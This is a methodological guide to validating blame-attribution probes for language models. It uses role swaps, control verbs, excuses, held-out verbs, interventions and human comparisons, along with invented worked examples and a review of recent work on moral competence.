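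The other columns matter as much as the blame score. If "by accident" also makes a model less likely to agree that Anna caused the death, or that the death was bad, the phrase may be softening all of its answers. Responsibility attribution should be selective, as it was when patient B gave up drinking. Anna's blame should change while her causal role stays the same, and Tom should receive blame only when he gave the order. A score from hidden states should pass the same test. If a probe that separates "killed" from "hugged" gives all seven sentences equal scores, it is probably detecting violent death rather than responsibility.

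Human data on the same sentences should determine how far each excuse lowers the score, since an accident can be careless, and a soldier who follows orders may deserve nearly as much blame as the person who gave them. Excuses should be tested separately before they are combined, because when a sentence adds two at once, such as an accident on somebody's orders, a wrong answer no longer shows which fact the model mishandled.

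The other three verbs accept these additions less easily:

- **Abused:** "By accident" and "in self-defence" both sound strange with this verb, as "justifiably" did. "Anna hit Mary" accepts all three excuses.
- **Betrayed:** "On orders" works, but "by accident" tends to change the meaning from disloyalty to giving something away. "Anna told the police where Mary was hiding" leaves room for fear, duty or a slip of the tongue.
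- **Neglected:** "In self-defence" makes no sense here, and "by accident" suggests forgetting, which made people blame the agent more in the experiments of Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong.

When an added excuse clashes with the verb, a model's answer is hard to interpret. The model may ignore the excuse because it can't take excuses into account, or because it reasonably gives more weight to the verb than to a phrase that doesn't fit. The plainer descriptions avoid this problem, but they no longer test the words "abused", "betrayed" and "neglected".

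## How to validate a new probe, step by step

Each of the main experiments ruled out some explanations of its results and left others open.

| Experiment | Held constant | Explanation excluded | Explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemi and colleagues, pronoun choice | The verbs, while readers differed | The verb alone determines the answer | "Because she" gives a motive and blames nobody |
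| Denning and colleagues, role classifier | The words, while roles and grammar changed | Noun order or the word "by" gives the roles away | Hidden states hold roles in a form the classifier misses |
| Zhang and McCoy | The grammar, while nouns changed places | The state records only which words are present | The state records noun order, not agents |
| Reblitz-Richardson, "betrayed" and "greeted" | All but one word | Sentence structure gives the label away | The probe detects loaded verbs |
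| Reblitz-Richardson, same-verb pairs | The main verb | The probe memorised particular words | The changed words are pleasant or unpleasant |
| Liga and colleagues | Format, length and answer words | The heads respond only to "morally" | The heads respond to misfortune, with or without a culprit |
| Oh and Demberg | The dilemma, while labels and order changed | Unbalanced options look like a preference | The model has no preference between the victims |
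| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | The quarrel, while the telling changed | Answers vary by chance between runs | New answer labels changed some verdicts |
| Sharma and colleagues | The story, while genders changed | Men and women appear in different quarrels | Models are lenient towards women in either role |
| Xiang and colleagues | The story, while the numbers changed | Loaded words drive the ratings | Credit for success follows force alone |
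| Lee and colleagues | The dilemma, while the default changed | The model prefers one outcome | The model prefers the word "no" |

Existing studies mostly have different gaps, so one study could close many of them by combining the designs. No published study appears to have done this for sentences about killing, abuse, betrayal and neglect. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since there is no need to run the more demanding ones on a probe that has already failed.

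### State the claim

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is named for. A blame probe's output should change when blame changes, but not when only something else changes. The researcher has to write down in advance what the probe is supposed to show, because different claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model names the wrongdoer in short sentences | Answers that survive role swaps and rewording |
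| Its answers depend on blame, not only on harm | Comparisons with blameless harms and excuses |
| Its hidden states record who is to blame | A probe that beats the lexical floor on new verbs |
| It uses that record when it answers | An intervention that moves the answer |
| It judges as people do | Human ratings of the same sentences |

The plan should also state which result would count against the claim. For example, the claim might be that the model favours the agent more after harmful verbs than after neutral ones, by at least 0.3 on verbs we haven't used before. A smaller difference would count against that claim, whereas no particular result would count against "the model understands blame". Liga and colleagues made this kind of commitment when they fixed the range of ratios that would count as no meaningful preference for moral content.

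### Have blind raters check the sentences

Whoever writes a sentence knows who is supposed to be at fault in it, so other people should check the sentence, as they did for Liga and colleagues. Automatic checks can come first. In that study, no phrase could contain a word that the score counts as an answer, and no two pairs could share half of their content words.

For a probe of blame, raters should answer separately whether something bad happened, whether anyone acted wrongly, who caused the harm and who is to blame. They also need the option "nobody". If a sentence is kept when at least four of five raters name the intended person, five raters guessing at random between Anna and Mary would keep it 19% of the time. Adding "nobody" as a third answer lowers that to 4.5%.

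The rule limits the test to clear cases, because it removes sentences on which people disagree. Most of the removed sentences would probably be about neglect and betrayal, where judging responsibility depends heavily on a duty or promise that the sentence doesn't mention. It's better to keep the disputed sentences separately and check later whether the model is unsure about them too.

### Measure what the words give away

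Before training a probe on hidden states, the researcher should measure the lexical floor on the same split of training and test sentences that the probe will use. Reblitz-Richardson kept both halves of each pair on the same side of the split, and counted an accuracy of 0.40 as 0.60 because a classifier that is reliably wrong has also found a pattern. For the same-verb pairs, Reblitz-Richardson's procedure requires the probe to beat the lexical floor by at least ten percentage points.

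A role swap makes the floor easy to calculate. "Anna killed Mary" and "Mary killed Anna" contain the same words, but if the label is the killer's name, their labels are different. A classifier that ignores word order receives the same input for both, so it gets one right and its accuracy is 50%.

Using both active and passive sentences doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a rule that picks the first name unless the sentence contains "by" gets them all right. The researcher should run such rules as additional baselines, along with the static word embeddings that test for pleasantness.

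### Swap the roles and vary the voice

The following example is invented. A researcher gives a model each of four sentences, followed by "The person to blame is", and computes

b = log P("Anna") − log P("Mary")

| Sentence | Agent | First name | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna killed Mary. | Anna | Anna | 2.6 |
| Mary killed Anna. | Mary | Mary | −1.8 |
| Mary was killed by Anna. | Anna | Mary | 1.0 |
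| Anna was killed by Mary. | Mary | Anna | −0.2 |

The sign is right every time, so the model's accuracy is 100%. But the scores range from a strong preference to almost none. To find out why, let A be +1 when Anna is the agent and −1 when Mary is, and let F be +1 when Anna comes first and −1 when Mary does. Then

b = n + a·A + f·F

where n is the preference for the name "Anna", a is the effect of being the agent, and f is the effect of being mentioned first. Each of them is an average of the four scores with suitable signs:

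n = (2.6 − 1.8 + 1.0 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.4

a = (2.6 + 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.2) / 4 = 1.4

f = (2.6 + 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.8

The agent effect is the largest. Making Anna the agent instead of Mary raises b by 2a, or 2.8, which multiplies the odds of "Anna" by about 16. Other things being equal, the model is also more likely to name whoever comes first, and slightly more likely to answer "Anna" than "Mary".

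Accuracy does not separate the effect of the roles from a preference for one name. If the preference for "Anna" were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the last score would be +0.1 and accuracy would drop to 75%, even though the model would be following the roles exactly as before.

Word association alone predicts an agent effect of zero. A score that depends only on which words are present has to be the same for "Anna killed Mary" and "Mary killed Anna", and the same for the two passives. The agent effect is made up entirely of those two differences:

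a = [(b₁ − b₂) + (b₃ − b₄)] / 4

Here b₁ to b₄ are the scores in the order of the table. If both differences are zero, the agent effect a is also zero, however strongly "killed" is associated with blame. A model that always picks the first name also has an agent effect of zero, because its two differences are equal and opposite.

With four scores and three effects, one combination is left over:

(b₁ + b₂ − b₃ − b₄) / 4

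It is zero here because the numbers were chosen to fit. In real data it would show whether the preference for "Anna" differs between active and passive sentences. A large value would mean that the three effects don't describe the model well.

### Add a cleft sentence

The first-mention effect of 0.8 could come from being mentioned first or from being the grammatical subject, because the same person is both in all four sentences. A cleft sentence such as "It was Mary who Anna killed" separates the two properties. Mary comes first, but Anna is the subject of "killed" and the agent.

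If s is the effect of being the subject and f now covers only being mentioned first, each construction has its own prediction for half the difference between the version with Anna as agent and the version with Mary as agent:

active: a + f + s = 2.2

passive: a − f − s = 0.6

cleft: a − f + s

The first two values come from the table and give a = 1.4 and f + s = 0.8, as before. Only the cleft value can separate f from s. If it is 2.0, then s is 0.7 and f is 0.1, so the model mostly favours the subject. If it is 0.8, then s is 0.1 and f is 0.7.

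Clefts also emphasize the person they name first, and they are rare enough in ordinary text that a small model may misread them. "It was Anna who Mary was killed by" is even clumsier, but the researcher can use its prediction, a + f − s, to check the other three.

### Subtract what "greeted" would give

An agent effect of 1.4 shows that the model follows the roles, but not that it responds to the harm. The prompt "The person to blame is" implies that somebody is to blame, so the model has to pick a name even when nobody did anything wrong, and it may pick whoever did something.

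In the same invented example, the researcher runs the four sentences again with "greeted" and gets an agent effect of 0.9. Only the remainder is specific to harm:

1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5

Nearly two thirds of the original effect, measured in log odds, was a tendency to name whoever performed the action, harmful or not. Replacing Mary with Anna as the agent multiplies the odds of "Anna" over "Mary" by 16 after "killed" and by 6 after "greeted", so harm accounts for a factor of about 2.7.

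"Greeted" is a convenient but imperfect control. A greeting barely affects Mary, while a killing changes her completely, and a model might favour the agents of any verb with a large effect on the patient. "Woke", "carried" and "dressed" are closer matches. It also helps to test the ending "The person to thank is". A model that only favours the agents of forceful verbs will still prefer killers to greeters there, but it should not if it distinguishes harm from help.

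The 0.5 could still come from causing harm rather than deserving blame, so the researcher also needs sentences in which someone causes harm without being to blame, such as "Anna unknowingly infected Mary". If that sentence gives an agent effect of 1.2, then 0.3 of the 0.5 appears even when Anna is blameless, and at most 0.2 can come from blame. The infection is also less serious than a killing, so raters should help to find blameless and blameworthy harms of similar severity. The raffle sentences of Liga and colleagues show that these controls can explain much of an effect that looked moral.

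### Remove the cue, then add excuses

The word "blame" in the prompt is a cue. To measure its influence, the researcher can keep the sentences and replace the prompt's ending with one unrelated to morality, such as "The taller person is".

| Invented agent effects | "The person to blame is" | "The taller person is" |
|---|---|---|
| killed | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| greeted | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| difference | 0.5 | 0.1 |

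Killers score slightly higher even when the question is about height, perhaps because readers imagine them as larger. Subtracting this difference from the one for the blame question leaves 0.4, which depends on both the harm and the question. If the two differences had been equal, the killers' higher score would not have depended on the question, and there would be no reason to think the probe measures blame.

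Next, the researcher adds each excuse to all four sentences to see whether it changes the agent effect or only the preference for a name or a position. The agent effect should shrink after "The person to blame is" and stay about the same after "The person who caused the death is". Leaving the excuses until this step saves work, because if a model can't distinguish the killer from the victim, its answers about self-defence can't be interpreted either.

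### Test the probe on verbs it has never seen

Combining four verbs with a hundred pairs of names gives 400 items, each made up of the four sentences above, but these are not 400 independent tests of how the model treats harm. If the model handles "betrayed" unusually, that will affect all hundred items with that verb, and adding more names will only make the estimate of that effect more precise.

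The standard error makes this concrete. Let V be the number of verbs, N the number of name pairs for each, and let s_verb and s_name be the standard deviations of the effect between verbs and between name pairs. Then

standard error = √( s_verb² / V + s_name² / (V × N) )

Adding more names shrinks only the second term. In the table, the average harm-specific effect and both standard deviations are 0.5. These numbers are invented too.

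| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 verbs, 100 name pairs, treated as 400 independent items | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 4 verbs, 100 name pairs, verbs treated as a sample | 0.25 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| 40 verbs, 10 name pairs, verbs treated as a sample | 0.083 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

When the analysis accounts for items that share a verb, the first 400 items provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval includes zero. Spreading the same number of items over forty verbs gives a clear result. The narrow interval in the first row would be roughly correct only if the researcher made no claim beyond those four verbs.

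A statistical model can treat verbs as a sample by giving each its own deviation. For verb j, the agent effect is

aⱼ = α + δ·Hⱼ + uⱼ

where α is the average effect for neutral verbs, Hⱼ is 1 for harmful verbs and 0 for neutral ones, δ is the extra effect of harm, and uⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that verb. The researcher reports δ, with an interval that reflects how much the uⱼ vary. Niemi and colleagues used a model of this type for their human data. Names need the same treatment if the researcher wants to generalise to other names, and so do language models. The 14 models of Liga and colleagues, for example, are too closely related to count as 14 independent cases.

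For a trained probe, the training and test sentences have to be split by verb. Keeping the two halves of a pair together, as Reblitz-Richardson did, isn't enough if another pair uses the same verb. All sentences with "killed" should be on one side of the split, preferably with "murdered" and "slaughtered", since what a probe learns from one verb can easily transfer to a close synonym. A harder test leaves whole kinds of harm out of training, for example by training on killing and abuse and testing on betrayal and neglect. Success would be evidence that the probe detects something the four harms have in common. That could still be unpleasantness, so the test set should also include the blameless harms.

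English has few suitable verbs. After "neglected", "abandoned" and "deserted", the options soon become uncommon. Longer phrases such as "left Mary without food" can provide more options, but they make it harder to match token counts.

The researcher can also use an invented verb, which has no associations of its own. In one version, the researcher tells the model that to "blick" someone is to pass on a secret they entrusted to you, and in the other, that it is to pass on a greeting they asked you to deliver. The sentence "Anna blicked Mary" is then identical in both versions, although the definitions still contain ordinary words with their own associations.

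### Intervene on the component

Patching is needed only for claims about how the model reaches its answer. The choice of sentences matters more than the technique. Patching between "Anna killed Mary" and "Mary killed Anna" keeps the words and the kind of event the same, so a component that changes the answer must carry information about the roles or the word order. Changing "killed" to "hugged" would change both the words and the kind of event.

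Comparing the swap's effect in active and passive sentences can distinguish a component that carries the agent from one that carries the first name. In the invented scores, the swap changes b from 2.6 to −1.8 in the active sentences, a difference of 4.4, which is 2(a + f). In the passive ones it changes b from 1.0 to −0.2, a difference of 1.2, which is 2(a − f). A component that carries the agent will push the answer towards the new agent in both cases, while one that carries the first name will push towards the new agent in the active sentences and away from it in the passive ones.

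If a component passes, the researcher can test whether its effect shrinks when Anna has an excuse and disappears when the question is about height. As in the 14-model study, the researcher should search for components with one set of verbs, test them with another, and compare them with randomly chosen components. Liga and colleagues cite work showing that patching can produce convincing but misleading localisations, so removing the component altogether is a useful check.

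### Compare with people, sentence by sentence

A model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still differ greatly from them. Suppose people rate Anna's blame at 9 out of 10 for a plain killing, 3 for an accident and 0 for self-defence, while a model gives 9, 7 and 6. The correlation is perfect, since each model rating is 6 plus a third of the human one, but the model assigns considerable blame to a woman who defended herself. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Grizzard and colleagues (2025) that found weak agreement with human moral judgements on measures other than correlation.

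The researcher should publish the difference between the model's rating and the human rating for every sentence. The most informative comparison is how much "by accident" lowers the human rating of a killing and how much it lowers the model's. A correlation across different verbs can come from severity alone, because killing is worse than neglecting on almost any scale.

People should answer the same question in the same format as the model. If 90% of them complete "The person to blame is" with "Anna", the human score is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, which can be compared with b. The two scores measure slightly different things, because the human score reflects how a group of people divides, while b reflects how a single model spreads its probability. The people who selected the sentences should not also provide these answers, because selection has already removed the cases they disagreed on.

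### Could a model pass by imitation?

Models are trained on a great deal of moral psychology, including many of the scenarios researchers use to test them. Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate moral outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The gap between the two leads to what they call the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises the problem by saying that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer is structured like the reasoning the answer appears to reflect.

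Haas and colleagues want evaluations that look for evidence that a model is not competent. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained the proposal to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The questions should be new to the model and designed so that it can't succeed by guessing the expected answer. One example is a case of artificial insemination that makes a father his own half-brother. Each question should also come in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short free answer instead of a multiple choice. The researcher should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but fine when it's for a surprise party, and the day of the week on which the lie is told makes no difference.

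The validation sequence meets much of this standard. The two sentences about self-defence are adversarial in this sense, because a model that just follows the phrase's usual association will get one of them wrong. The sequence is weakest on novelty, since "Anna killed Mary" resembles many sentences in any training set. This is a good reason to include the invented verbs.

Haas and colleagues also point out that morality varies between cultures and domains, a problem that better test design can't solve. In a blame probe, this variation affects some verbs much more than others. People in most places will blame Anna for an unprovoked killing, but they may disagree about whether leaving an elderly parent alone for a week is neglect. The human ratings should therefore come from the population the claim is about.

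### The case against matching verdicts

Comparing a model with human ratings is standard practice, and some philosophers think the field relies on it too much. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 68 tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent, and only 10 checked whether they were reasonable.

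Snoswell and colleagues object to reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A researcher who wants one correct answer then has to combine the disagreeing judgements, but different methods of combining them give different results, and the combined verdicts may contradict one another. Snoswell and colleagues would instead judge a model as we judge other people, by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it has adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

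This objection is weaker for "Anna killed Mary" than for most moral questions, because Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases. It is stronger for excuses, because nobody can say precisely how much blame a soldier deserves for killing someone under orders. An acceptable range is therefore a better target for excuses than the average human rating.

Another of their criticisms is a bigger problem for minimal sentences. They point out that almost all the surveyed papers give models cases in which the morally relevant features already stand out, and they compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. A three-word sentence about a killing is an extreme example. A model that judges it perfectly may still fail to notice neglect in forty pages of care-home records. The steps in this section can't fix this, so the researcher has to limit the claim to short sentences.

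According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Kilov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure more than verdicts by scoring how well models identify, weigh and combine the morally relevant features of a case, with ethicists as the baseline. Zhu and Lazar cite the results on both sides of the debate, noting that people judged the models' moral reasoning to be at a human level or better under favourable conditions, but that morally irrelevant factors could shift it in indefensible ways.

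Asking the model why it blames Anna is no substitute for these tests, because none of the 69 papers examined whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that all 13 models it studied overwhelmingly used the language of mature moral reasoning, whatever their size, and that in some of them the stated reasons didn't match the choice. A researcher can still treat the explanation as a prediction and test it. If the stated reason for blaming Anna is that she acted deliberately, the model should blame her less when she didn't.

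### When the test is at fault

Strict tests can also underestimate a model. Zhu and Lazar re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with scoring lists written by philosophers. In their sample of 100 cases, the open-ended answers of three leading models earned 68% to 72% of the available points. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write scoring lists themselves, the lists covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting these criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

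Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. Their evidence for the original test's flaws is stronger than their evidence for the models' ability. The list written by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, only eight percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. Perhaps even small models can identify which considerations matter, as Zhu and Lazar believe, but a model can also easily cover many points by writing a long list, without weighing any of them.

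Researchers should scrutinize a blame probe that fails as carefully as one that succeeds. If the agent effect is zero, they should first ask the model who killed whom, try a different ending, and check whether both names are among its likely next words. If the model is more likely to continue with "the killer" than with either name, b can be meaningless.

### Is reliable behaviour enough?

*Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that much of this is more than we need, because developers can deploy a system responsibly without first establishing that it has genuine moral understanding. The paper redefines moral competence as a functional property, judged by whether the system behaves reliably, accepts correction and earns public trust.

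For many uses, accurate answers are enough. A newspaper that wants a program to sort short crime reports by who harmed whom can compare a few thousand of the program's answers with an editor's. If the error rate is low and stays low, the newspaper doesn't need to know whether the program judges who is responsible. It still needs to test the program with role swaps, changes of wording and unseen verbs, but it can leave out the interventions.

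May and his co-authors reply that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. Behavioural tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. A program that links "killed" to the first name could work for years on active-voice reports, then fail when the newspaper buys a wire service that mostly uses the passive. How much this reply matters depends on how far the later cases differ from the tested ones, and on what happens to Mary if the program names her as the killer.
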